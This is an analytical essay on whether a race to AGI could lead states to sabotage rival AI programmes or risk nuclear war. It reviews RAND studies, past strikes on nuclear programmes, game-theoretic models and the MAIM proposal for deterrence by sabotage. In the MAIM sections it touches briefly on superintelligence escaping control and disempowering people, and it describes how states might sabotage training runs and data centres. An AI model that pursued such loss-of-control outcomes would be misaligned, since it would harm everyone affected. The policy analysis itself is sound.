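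Attacking makes sense only if it would stop or slow the rival, which depends on how companies build AGI. If AGI requires a few enormous data centres, an attacker has obvious targets. Destroying data centres achieves less if developers can spread the work over many sites, or if a small team with a better algorithm can do it.

A state considering an attack has to weigh the risk that the victim will retaliate, allies will desert the attacker, or a limited strike will grow into a general war. More effective attacks tend to be riskier. RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If so, the only attack sure to cripple a rival's programme is also the one most likely to bring nuclear retaliation. Malware is much less risky and less provocative,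 but the victim can usually repair the damage.

**The apparent inevitability of conflict.** A leader who expects to fight the rival eventually may prefer to fight while the odds are better. Burdette and Demelash also include here the expectation that a stronger rival would make intolerable demands, even without a war. This variable explains why the United States did not consider bombing British nuclear facilities in the 1940s. Britain's bomb also shifted the balance of power, but Americans did not expect Britain to use it against them.

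These variables can compensate for each other. Suppose a leader rates the harm of nuclear war at 100 and the harm of subjugation by a rival with AGI at 60. If an attack would reduce the expected harm from subjugation by a given number of points on this scale, the leader should accept at most that percentage risk of nuclear war.

| Chance of subjugation without an attack | Share of that danger an attack would remove | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war |
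|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 1% |
| 30% | 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 20% | 11% |
| 90% | 80% | 43% |

*Invented figures. The calculation ignores every cost of an attack except nuclear war.*

A leader who is nearly certain of subjugation would accept an 11 percent risk of nuclear war to launch an attack that would probably fail. So the low odds that sabotage would stop an AI programme may not be reassuring if the other side is desperate enough. In the top row, the leader doubts that subjugation is coming and would not accept even a small risk of nuclear war.

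According to the published version, leaders might "roll the iron dice" and go to war if they held the most dangerous combination of beliefs: that AGI would shift the balance of power decisively and irrevocably, that this would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, that force could prevent it, and that they could avoid a general war that would destroy them anyway. These conditions are demanding, and a leader who held all four beliefs might still hesitate, which helps explain why Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely.

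### Why the leader might attack

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios in which pressure to act could lead to military action. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

This reverses the usual fear, in which a country that is losing the race attacks. The reversal makes sense because a state that already has AGI has seen what the technology can do, so it can judge much better than a state without AGI what it would lose if a rival had one too, though it may still misjudge how close the rival is. A state without AGI has to guess both how powerful its rival's system is and how close it is to completion.

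The monopolist would also have better means of attack. AGI might help it find weaknesses in the rival's networks, plan sabotage and defend against the response, so it might come to believe that an attack would do it little harm. A state that is behind would be attacking a stronger country that may be about to become much stronger. It could also try to steal the technology instead, an option the monopolist lacks.

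The monopolist also has more to gain than a laggard from an attack that only delays its rival. Sabotage that sets a rival back six months does little for a state that is two years behind. But if a state's AGI is already speeding up its own research, six months might extend its lead enough to make it permanent, or its leaders might at least think so.

But there is a good argument that the laggard could be the more reckless of the two. If it did nothing, the monopolist would lose its advantage and return to rough equality, whereas the laggard might expect permanent subordination. That would make the laggard more reckless if leaders are moved more by the fear of a terrible loss than by the hope of keeping a gain. A decisive advantage would also give the monopolist gentler ways to keep it, such as demanding that the rival stop or offering to share the benefits.

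The nuclear danger depends partly on which side attacks. If the United States had AGI and sabotaged China's programme to keep its monopoly, China would probably be the first to face a decision about using nuclear weapons. Its leaders would be behind in the race and under attack, with few other ways to pressure a much stronger enemy. If China attacked American data centres to prevent a monopoly, the United States could respond with conventional weapons or its own cyberattacks and then resume its programme. An attack by the leader might therefore be more likely to end in nuclear use than an attack by the follower, and it might also be more likely to happen. Burdette and Demelash's conclusion supports only the claim that the leader is more likely to attack, while the claim about nuclear use depends on how desperate the victim is.

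The closest historical case is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. Some American officers and public figures wanted to use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, but President Truman never tried. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. American leaders also thought they had more time. In September 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, although the Soviet Union had tested a bomb three weeks earlier.

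The Soviet Union lost the race to build the first atomic bomb. Stalin's spies told him about the American project while it was under way, and he had it copied. This one case fits the judgement that preventive war is unlikely, and it shows a state that was behind choosing to steal the technology. It doesn't support the view that a state with a monopoly is more likely to attack, because the United States let its nuclear monopoly end without attacking.

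### From "war" to "attack"

The working paper and the published version reach almost the same conclusion in different terms. In the working paper, Burdette and Demelash write that preventive *war* is relatively more likely to come from an attempt to preserve a monopoly. In the published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they say the same of preventive *attacks*, and they ask about pressures for "preventive military action" rather than the risks of preventive war. In both versions, they judge the probability of war to be low.

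An attack on a rival's AI programme need not start a war. A state could damage a rival's data centre, and the rival could decide not to retaliate. So the low probability of war does not mean that limited strikes or sabotage are equally unlikely, and it would be a mistake to quote RAND as saying that states will leave each other's AI programmes alone.

In the published version, leaders considering a preventive attack must believe they can avoid an escalation "that could guarantee the same fate". Fear of a general war, and of nuclear retaliation in it, thus makes an attack less attractive. But leaders act on their own estimate of the risk of escalation, which may be too low. A government that correctly foresaw nuclear retaliation would probably hold back, so the attacks that happen would tend to be launched by governments that expected little escalation, some of them wrongly.

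RAND researchers also published an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* titled "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't". But "low" and "probably" cover a wide range of probabilities. A 2 percent and a 20 percent chance of war between nuclear powers are both low, and a government would prepare for them very differently.

### Does believing in AGI make war more likely?

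In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that a state could launch a preventive attack because it fears a rival is about to become capable of an AI-enabled disarming strike, even if such a strike is a fantasy, as Fearon argues.

History gives some reason to expect such mistakes. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the causes of war, real advantages from striking first are very rare, but states often think they have found one. The notes concern military attacks, not the race to invent something, but the same governments would be judging the AI race, with less evidence than generals had about railways or missiles.

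*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, published by Perry World House, argues that AGI would help armies make better and faster decisions but would face many of the obstacles that already make it hard for one great power to defeat another decisively. The more policymakers agree, the less pressure they should feel to race in secret or to attack a rival's programme.

Clark concludes from RAND's work that a leader who becomes convinced AI will transform the world may also become more willing to attack. This is uncomfortable for people who expect that transformation, because they usually want governments to understand it. Clark presents this as a trap for people who work on AI policy, who must choose between explaining how powerful AI could become and mostly keeping quiet in the hope that its arrival will be stabilising.

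Keeping quiet seems the worse choice. Leaders would still become convinced, but only later, when a rival's dramatic advance made the matter obvious. They would then form their first opinions about AGI in a crisis, before anyone had protected the data centres or opened a channel to the other side.

The published RAND study associates the greatest danger with leaders expecting that AGI will give a decisive advantage in war, that the advantage will come quickly, and that rivals will never catch up. A leader can expect AGI to transform medicine, science and the economy without expecting it to find every missile submarine. Leaders who hear about AI's potential should therefore also hear the reasons to doubt that it can disarm a nuclear power. Some fears about AI may even encourage restraint, as the shared dangers in Root's models can.

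The effect of uncertainty is less clear. The abstract of RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race to artificial general intelligence") describes a study that draws on earlier power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons to examine what actions states might take against each other's AI programmes. According to the abstract, uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the size and nearness of the danger remain unclear. Both effects seem plausible, since a cautious leader might wait for better information and a fearful one might assume the worst.

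Sarah Kreps thinks the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the main danger, so a faster and more open race might be safer. This conflicts with Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that expecting rapid change makes an attack more likely. A fast race gives states less time to misread a rival's progress, but it also gives the loser less time to catch up. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, because in a fast but secret race leaders would have the same poor information and less time to check it.

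### Sixty years of strikes and near misses

States have often considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme, and a few have done so. These cases are the best available test of RAND's reasoning, because in each one a government feared a technology that its rival did not yet have or had only just acquired.

| Year | Attacker and target | What the attack did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Israel against Iraq | Destroyed the Osirak reactor | Iraq began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium |
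| 1991 | US-led coalition against Iraq | Bombed known nuclear sites during the Gulf War | Inspectors found many sites the planners had missed |
| 2007 | Israel against Syria | Destroyed a reactor under construction | Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it |
| About 2010 | Reportedly the United States and Israel against Iran | Damaged about 1,000 centrifuges with the Stuxnet malware | Iran replaced them and expanded its programme |
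| 2025 | Israel and the United States against Iran | Heavily damaged the main enrichment sites | Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar |

*The main attacks on nuclear programmes since 1981.*

The pattern fits the four variables quite well. The attackers already regarded the target as an enemy, expected it to become much more dangerous, and believed it could do them only limited harm in return. Iraq was fighting Iran in 1981 and could not open a second front against Israel. In 2025, Iran gave warning before it fired at the base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped soon afterwards.

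How well the strikes worked depended on the target. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each relied on one large reactor that aircraft could destroy in minutes. Iran had learned from Iraq's experience and spread its enrichment plants across several sites, one of them under a mountain. After the 2025 strikes, international inspectors could not verify what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. The United States was at war with Iran again in 2026, and in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) judges that strategic air power failed in that war even with the help of AI.

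A modern AI programme resembles Iran's nuclear programme in 2025 more than Iraq's in 1981. Its data centres are large and visible, but there are many of them, and engineers can copy a finished model to another site, which they can't do with a reactor. Advanced chip plants are more like Iraq's Osirak reactor because they are few and take years to replace. Destroying one would limit the rival's future computers but leave its existing ones intact. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing and hardening data centres and keeping spares, and Frelinger and Mueller also include resilience in their Rideout strategy.

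Secrecy helped prevent escalation in 2007. Israel did not admit to bombing the Syrian reactor until 2018, and Syria denied having had one, so it could ignore the attack without openly backing down. Stuxnet's designers made the damage look like faulty equipment. Mueller points out that sabotage, cyberattacks and even assassinations in an AI race might stay hidden. That makes them harder to deter with threats of punishment, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Covert attacks may therefore be more likely than open strikes, even if they are less likely to start a war.

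Iran attacked AI infrastructure in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, when it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. This shows that a government at war may attack data centres, even those a foreign company owns in a third country. But it was not the kind of preventive attack RAND describes, because Iran was not trying to stop a rival from reaching AGI.

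### What happens when the target has nuclear weapons?

None of the targets in the table had nuclear weapons, which limits what these cases can show about an attack on China, Russia or the United States. The attackers took relatively small risks. The danger they faced was also smaller than the one AGI might pose, because an Iraqi bomb would have gravely threatened Israel but would not have let Iraq rule the world. Attacking a major power's AI programme would be much riskier, but leaders might also see the programme as a much greater danger. The historical strikes don't show which of these would weigh more.

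Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, most of them while facing powerful enemies, and none suffered a preventive air strike on its programme before its first bomb. This supports RAND's view that such attacks are rare, and suggests that governments usually accept a rival's new weapon even after calling it intolerable.

China in the 1960s is an especially useful case. American officials spent much of 1963 and 1964 studying how to stop China from getting the bomb, including by air strikes and sabotage. In July 1963, President Kennedy had an envoy raise the problem with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in joint action. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, even though the Americans had regarded Mao's government as reckless and China could not have struck the United States with nuclear weapons. China tested its first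 bomb the following month.

The Soviet Union came closer to attacking a country that already had the bomb. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, when China had a small nuclear arsenal and few ways to deliver it. That August, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear facilities. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders intended to attack or only wanted to frighten China into negotiating.

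They did not attack, and talks began in October. But China's leaders suspected the talks were a cover for a surprise attack, so they left Beijing and put the armed forces, including the missile units, on alert. A threat of preventive attack had led a nuclear-armed state to prepare for a war that its enemy was not about to start.

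## What do mathematical models say about striking first?

The commitment problem gives a declining state a reason to attack before its rival grows stronger. A simple calculation shows how bad the state must expect its future to be before an attack seems worth the risk.

### An invented example

Suppose two states are in a dispute over something worth 100 points to each. One of them has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today, but expects only a 10 percent chance later, once its rival has advanced AI. Fighting would reduce its payoff by 5 points. Attacking now is therefore worth 45 points and waiting is worth 10, a difference of 35.

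The attack might also lead to nuclear war, in which the state would lose 1,000 points, ten times the stake. Each percentage point of added nuclear risk lowers the value of attacking by 10 points, so the state gains by attacking only if the attack raises the chance of nuclear war by less than 3.5 percentage points.

If the rival would also lose 5 points by fighting, both would do better if they agreed to split the stake evenly. But the rival could renegotiate later, when it would win 90 percent of the time, so the declining state has little reason to trust the offer. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, credit the political scientist Robert Powell with the standard demonstration that a shift in power can cause war in this way even when both sides have complete information.

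| Change to the example | Highest acceptable added risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5% |
| Chance of winning now is 30% | 1.5% |
| Chance of winning later is zero | 4.5% |
| Chance of winning later is 45% | 0% |
| Fighting costs 20 points | 2% |
| Nuclear war costs 100 times the stake | 0.35% |
| Nuclear war costs twice the stake | 17.5% |
| Nuclear war costs the same as the stake | 35% |

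*Invented figures. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others.*

The result depends most on how much worse nuclear war is than losing. If it is ten times worse, even a state that is certain to win if it strikes now and lose if it waits should accept at most a 10 percent risk of nuclear war. If leaders think subjugation would be nearly as bad as destruction, a very large risk can be justified even when neither winning now nor losing later is certain.

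A state has a reason to attack only if it expects a large enough decline in its chances. If it expects them to fall only from 50 to 45 percent, it gains nothing by attacking, because the war would harm it as much as the decline. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and such leaders would expect no decline. But Rendall and his colleagues also think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly.

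The limit applies only to the risk that an attack adds. If the state believes waiting carries a 5 percent chance of nuclear war, it could accept a total risk of up to 8.5 percent from attacking. In a crisis where both sides expect the worst, leaders can therefore come to see an attack as reasonable even if they would have rejected it a month earlier. The calculation assumes that leaders weigh each outcome by its probability, which real leaders may not do.

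### What would a promise have to cost?

In Patell and Guest's game, one state, which they take to be the United States, is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Its rival does not know whether the leading state is restrained or would use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival. The rival can start a preventive conflict now, in which each side loses c, or wait and risk a larger loss, V_B, if the leading state turns out to be aggressive.

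With no other information, the rival does better by attacking if the chance of aggression is above c/V_B, where c is the rival's loss from conflict and V_B is its loss from being dominated. If those losses are 20 and 80, the threshold is 25 percent.

The leading state can try to reassure its rival by making a promise that carries a penalty if broken, such as a loss of reputation. In the model, this works only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination. If the penalty is smaller, an aggressive state would make the same promise, wait until it had the advantage and then break it. It is hard to think of a penalty that would outweigh control of the world. Even a sincere promise may not last, because the leaders who made it may change their minds or leave office.

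The model has no separate outcome for nuclear war, so its cost has to be part of c. Patell and Guest assume that domination is worse for the rival than conflict. In the first example, where losing everything costs 100 points, fighting costs 5 and nuclear war costs 1,000, this assumption holds only if the chance of the conflict going nuclear is below 9.5 percent. Above that, the rival should wait even if it is sure that the leading state is aggressive.

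### RAND's race without an attack

Some models of the AGI race leave out attacks. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma report, two countries each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating, which means neglecting safety. The first to develop AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to reflect the greater danger of catastrophe.

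The report uses only symbols. In the table below, A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20 percent.

| This country's choice | Shared cost 10, rival at baseline | Shared cost 10, rival accelerates | Shared cost 30, rival at baseline | Shared cost 30, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 26 | 60 | 6 |
| Accelerate | 74 | 50 | 54 | 30 |

*Expected payoff to one country, with invented values in RAND's formulas.*

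When the shared cost c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both end up with 50, although they would have had 60 if neither had accelerated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it occurs whenever c is less than (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 24 with these numbers.

When the shared cost is 30, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. A country that accelerates alone ends up worse off than if it had held back. If its rival is already accelerating, a country bears the shared cost either way, so slowing down would only reduce its chance of being first. Greater danger therefore makes it easier to keep a race from starting, but gives neither country a reason to slow down alone once one has begun. Restraint lasts only if each country believes the other is holding back, which is why RAND puts so much weight on verification.

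RAND also considers a longer race, in which AGI might arrive in any round and both countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier when AGI seems far away, because these earnings matter more. In the version with a shared cost of 10, suppose both countries keep to one pace until AGI arrives. If there is a 10 percent chance that AGI will arrive in a given round, restraint holds as long as it earns each country at least 1.6 points a round more than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference has to be at least 14 points. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, but only if it can detect cheating.

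In this game, a country that falls behind can respond only by speeding up, because the moves don't include an attack or nuclear war. RAND counts conflict between great powers among the dangers in the shared cost, but the countries incur that cost only when AGI arrives, and a preventive attack would come earlier.

In the version with a shared cost of 10, a country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates can expect 26 points. If an attack could force the race back to the baseline pace, the country could expect 60. If attacking had no other downside, it should accept up to a 3.4 percent risk of a nuclear war in which it would lose 1,000 points. But a rival that foresaw the attack would have no reason to accelerate, which is roughly the hope behind MAIM.

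The payoff for coming second also matters a lot. Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American firms reach AGI first, which would mean that China's payoff for coming second (B) could be close to its payoff for coming first (A). China would then gain little by accelerating and even less by attacking. RAND lists such a second-mover advantage among the possibilities that would change its results.

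### Root's race with sabotage and strikes

Root includes attack in a game between the United States and China. The first version is again a prisoner's dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the two states end up sabotaging each other.

Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. RAND's summary of the paper doesn't mention nuclear war as a move or an outcome, so the results are better evidence about the temptation to attack than about whether an attack would turn nuclear.

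The effect of repeated play is surprising because repetition usually helps players cooperate, as each can punish the other later for cheating. In RAND's model of the longer race, repetition does help cooperation when AGI is far off. One possible explanation is that a wonder weapon could end the game. A state that expected to disarm its rival would not have to worry about later punishment, and the rival would have reason to strike before being disarmed.

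In Root's last version, shared dangers could lead the states to cooperate to stop AGI from spreading. These dangers would give each state a reason to hold back even if it did not trust its rival's intentions, though it would still need to know what the rival was doing.

### The "suicide region"

Shared danger has much less effect in the model from *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025). Tan, a finance researcher, wants to explain why the United States and China are investing so quickly in a technology that might destroy them both. In finance, uncertainty is usually a reason to delay an investment that cannot be undone.

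In the model, two states decide when to deploy AGI. Tan calls this a preemption game, but preempting a rival here means deploying first, not attacking. The symbols are:

- V, the economic value of AGI.
- S, the share of that value that goes to the state that comes second. In a winner-takes-all race it is close to zero.
- π, the probability that the AGI is safely aligned with its developers' aims. It rises with time spent on safety research.
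- D, the cost to each state of a global catastrophe if the AGI is not aligned.
- I, the money already sunk into the investment.

The state that deploys first expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I. The other expects SπV − (1 − π)D. A state is indifferent between the two positions when

V = I/((1 − 2S)π).

D cancels out because both states suffer the catastrophe no matter which of them causes it. Making the catastrophe ten times worse lowers both payoffs equally, so it doesn't change which position is better.

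Suppose I is 1, D is 100, π is 90 percent and the loser gets nothing. A state would want to deploy before its rival if AGI was worth more than about 1.1, but would expect to come out ahead only if AGI was worth more than 12.2. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If AGI is worth 5, the state that deploys expects to lose 6.5 and the one that waits expects to lose 10, so both race even though each expects a loss. Tan concludes that even a frightening accident would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

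### The threshold for a nuclear first strike

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which the threshold for striking first is

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Here π is the probability that a first strike neutralises the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate. D is the destructive cost of nuclear war, I is still the sunk investment cost, and V* is the minimum value of the prize that would justify striking. The payoff from waiting is about zero because the status quo survives.

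| Probability of success (π) | First-strike threshold, D = 100 | First-strike threshold, D = 200 | AGI deployment threshold, any D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 910 | 1,810 | 10 |
| 50% | 102 | 202 | 2 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 23.3 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 99.9% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

*Calculated from Tan's formulas with I = 1 and S = 0. In the last column, π is the probability that the AGI is aligned.*

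A state with poor chances of disarming its enemy would need a very large prize to justify striking first. For the attacker in the earlier example, with a 55 percent chance of destroying all 60 launchers, the prize would have to be worth 84, not much less than the harm from a nuclear war. When success is 99.9 percent likely, the threat of retaliation hardly matters.

AI could move a state down this table by revealing where its opponent's nuclear weapons are, a danger that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) raise in *Against racing to AGI*. But the state's leaders would still have no way to test their estimate of π.

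The race could also change the value of waiting. If a state with a 90 percent chance of success expected to lose 10 points by doing nothing, the prize it would need to justify a strike would fall from 12.2 points to 1.1. If it expected to lose more than 11, it would strike without any prize at all. A trailing state with only a 10 percent chance of success would need a prize worth 310 points even if it expected to lose 60 by waiting. In this model, desperation pushes a state towards a disarming strike only if the strike is fairly likely to work.

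### Does the size of the disaster really not matter?

Tan says the two cases differ because an AGI race has no credible threat of a second strike, since the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. If the loser has nuclear weapons, this assumes that AGI can disarm it. Patell and Guest think that would require several demanding technical conditions, and James Fearon doubts that it could be done.

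The two formulas also make different assumptions about what happens if a state waits. In the nuclear standoff it gets peace, while in the AGI race its rival deploys AGI with the same chance of catastrophe. Swapping these assumptions would change the algebra. If a state expected a devastating nuclear attack unless it struck first, it would lose D by waiting. The first-strike threshold would then be I/π − D, so a more destructive war would make the state more willing to strike. If two states in an AGI race could verify that neither was about to deploy, D would become a reason not to deploy. Tan accepts this second point but expects restraint to break down near the end of the race, when the trailing state might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing.

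A nuclear arsenal that survived the arrival of AGI would improve the loser's position by preventing conquest, which would mean a larger S in the model. With a 90 percent chance of alignment, the deployment threshold rises from 1.1 when the loser gets nothing to 2.2 when it gets a quarter of the value and 5.6 when it gets 40 percent. There would be less reason to hurry, though D would still be missing from the formula. In a 2026 revision, Tan calculates how much the loser must receive to delay deployment until it benefits the two states taken together. With the numbers used here, the loser must receive 48 percent, and having missiles that can protect its independence does not entitle it to that share.

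The trailing state could go further and threaten to use nuclear weapons if its rival deployed AGI at all. That would be a threat to start a nuclear war rather than to launch a second strike, because the rival would not have attacked it.

Adding this threat to Tan's model makes the risk of nuclear war affect the decision again. Suppose successful deployment has a probability r of provoking a nuclear attack, which would inflict a loss of N on the leading state. If the loser gets nothing, the threshold becomes I/π + rN. With N at 100, a 5 percent chance of nuclear attack raises the threshold from 1.1 to 6.1, and a 20 percent chance raises it to 21.1. Tan finds the same effect for any penalty that falls only on the state that deploys, and suggests deposits that an AI developer would forfeit for releasing an uncertified system.

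This works only because the state that comes second can choose not to launch, and its rival cannot control that choice. If leaders expected nuclear war whichever state deployed first, N would appear in both payoffs and cancel out, just as D does. So Tan's result holds for an accident that harms everyone equally, but not for a nuclear war that the trailing state can threaten to start if its rival deploys first.

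The rival also has to believe the threat. Carrying it out would probably destroy the state that made it, so it is credible only if that state's leaders think losing the race would be almost as bad as nuclear war, or if they can create a risk they don't fully control. Even a credible threat may fail. If AGI is worth 10 and the threshold is 6.1, the leading state will deploy anyway and accept the 5 percent chance of nuclear war.

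## Would threats to sabotage AI projects prevent nuclear war or bring it closer?

In Tan's model, a threat that falls only on the state that deploys AGI gives that state a reason to hold back. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies on this kind of threat, but with sabotage instead of a nuclear attack. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed MAIM in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Critics soon replied that MAIM would make war more likely, and Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the same centre, responded in September.

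### How the threat is meant to work

The argument begins with a state whose rival is about to build superintelligence. The system could kill or disempower people everywhere if the rival loses control of it, and the rival could dominate every other country if it keeps control. Either outcome would endanger the state's survival, so its leaders can decide to interfere without predicting which will happen. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that even the rival's allies would have good reason to worry about a loss of control.

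*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes threats of sabotage mainly to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers. A six-month lead is small while humans set the pace of research. If automated research ran ten times as fast, six months would bring as much progress as five years of human research.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how a state worried about a rival's AI project would escalate. The state would start with espionage. If its spies found a threatening project, it could secretly degrade the project's training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. Open cyberattacks would come next, followed by physical attacks on data centres and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the rival a chance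 to stop before the damage gets worse.

Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states already have the means to sabotage AI projects. The most advanced data centres contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware and are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that keeping such a standoff stable would take effort. They want governments to tell each other how they would escalate, and developers to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want projects to be open enough that a rival can tell a dangerous one from a data centre that runs consumer services. Hendrycks and Khoja ask governments not to protect AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation,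 since a threat of sabotage cannot deter a government whose project is too well protected to sabotage.

The proposal is modelled on nuclear deterrence, and it treats superintelligence as dangerous partly because it could undermine that deterrence, for example through much better missile defence. MIRI's list of steps does not name a nuclear strike, but it includes "broader hostilities", which has no upper limit and so could include one. The measures for containing escalation (the agreed steps, the remote sites and the inspections) could prevent a misunderstanding, but they would not restrain a government that understood its position and thought it was about to lose everything.

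The three authors present sabotage as a prediction rather than a recommendation, writing that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects" in a passage Michael Mazarr quotes in an essay for RAND. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, nevertheless found it unclear whether the paper was forecasting this behaviour or endorsing it. A defender of the paper who replied beneath their essay agreed that the paper could have been clearer. The defender read it as forecasting that states can cripple threatening projects and have reason to do so, and as recommending that states keep each other's projects vulnerable as the technology changes.

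Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that disrupting a rival's project would "clearly be warranted" if the rival began recursive AI self-improvement. They do not call for an attack on any existing project.

### Acting before instead of after

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the two arrangements ask leaders to do quite different things.

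| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| When a state acts | After a nuclear attack | Before its rival completes a capability |
| What it has to detect | Missiles or explosions | Progress in research and software |
| What its action does | Devastates the attacker | Delays or ruins a project |
| What must stay vulnerable | Both sides' cities | Both sides' AI projects |
| The danger of waiting for better information | Low, if its weapons can survive an attack | Possibly permanent subordination |

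*The two forms of deterrence compared.*

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the structures differ and find most objections based on the comparison unhelpful. They describe MAIM as preemption, though by the usual definitions it is prevention, and liken it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say it needs neither a retaliatory force nor proof of who carried out an attack, because an attack disrupts the project whoever carries it out. They also say MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can arrange something they can verify.

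For nuclear risk, though, the most important difference is the danger of waiting. A president who receives an ambiguous missile warning can wait if American submarines are safe at sea, but a leader who receives an ambiguous report about a rival's research may think that waiting is the most dangerous choice. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation.

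The 2025 strikes on Iran offer little reassurance as a precedent, because they did not settle the dispute over its nuclear program and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Anonymous sabotage is also in some tension with the plan to escalate in steps. An unexplained failure can delay a project, but it doesn't work as a warning to stop, because the rival may not know who caused it or even that anyone did. To warn the rival, the attacker has to reveal itself, and the rival then knows whom to punish.

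### Would the threat make anyone stop?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary published eight days after *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that a state threatened with sabotage may as well pursue superintelligence. It would lose its project by giving it up, just as it would if it carried on and the sabotage succeeded.

Suppose a state values success at 100 points and the project costs 5. Carrying on makes sense unless sabotage has more than a 95 percent chance of ruining the project. If the state's leaders value success at 1,000 points, the threshold rises to 99.5 percent. If they think the prize is unlimited, no threat of sabotage will deter them.

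MIRI doubts that sabotage could be anywhere near that reliable. Engineers who discover a sabotaged training run can return to a version saved before the damage. Malware that destroys hardware would have to reach different kinds of machines run by different organisations, and the operators could switch off the power once they noticed it. Even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges within its reach.

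MIRI therefore expects states to drift from denial (making the project fail) towards punishment (making the rival suffer for attempting it). In the example with a prize of 100 points, sabotage that works half the time leaves the project worth 45 points. To deter the rival, a punishment that was certain to follow would have to do more than 45 points of damage, nearly half the value of world domination. It is hard to inflict such a loss on a great power without going to war.

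Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because it makes the state spend money on protection instead of research and may steer it away from the most dangerous methods. If the state ignores repeated warnings, its rivals learn that its intentions are hostile and can consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not say what these steps are, though at this point a nuclear-armed state would have to decide how much it was willing to risk.

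### What would count as crossing the line?

A state can sabotage a dangerous project in time only if it can recognise one. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), thinks governments would focus too much on chips, computing power and data centres and too little on new algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

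Arnold worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence, or might miss a new design that mattered far more than the number of chips. Better spying would reduce these errors, but it could also provoke a rival, because a spy who can judge a project's progress can probably steal from it.

False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in a given year that a rival is attempting a recursion, and that an intelligence service detects 90 percent of real attempts but raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the years without one. An alarm would then have a 27 percent chance of being real. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a project that was not attempting a recursion.

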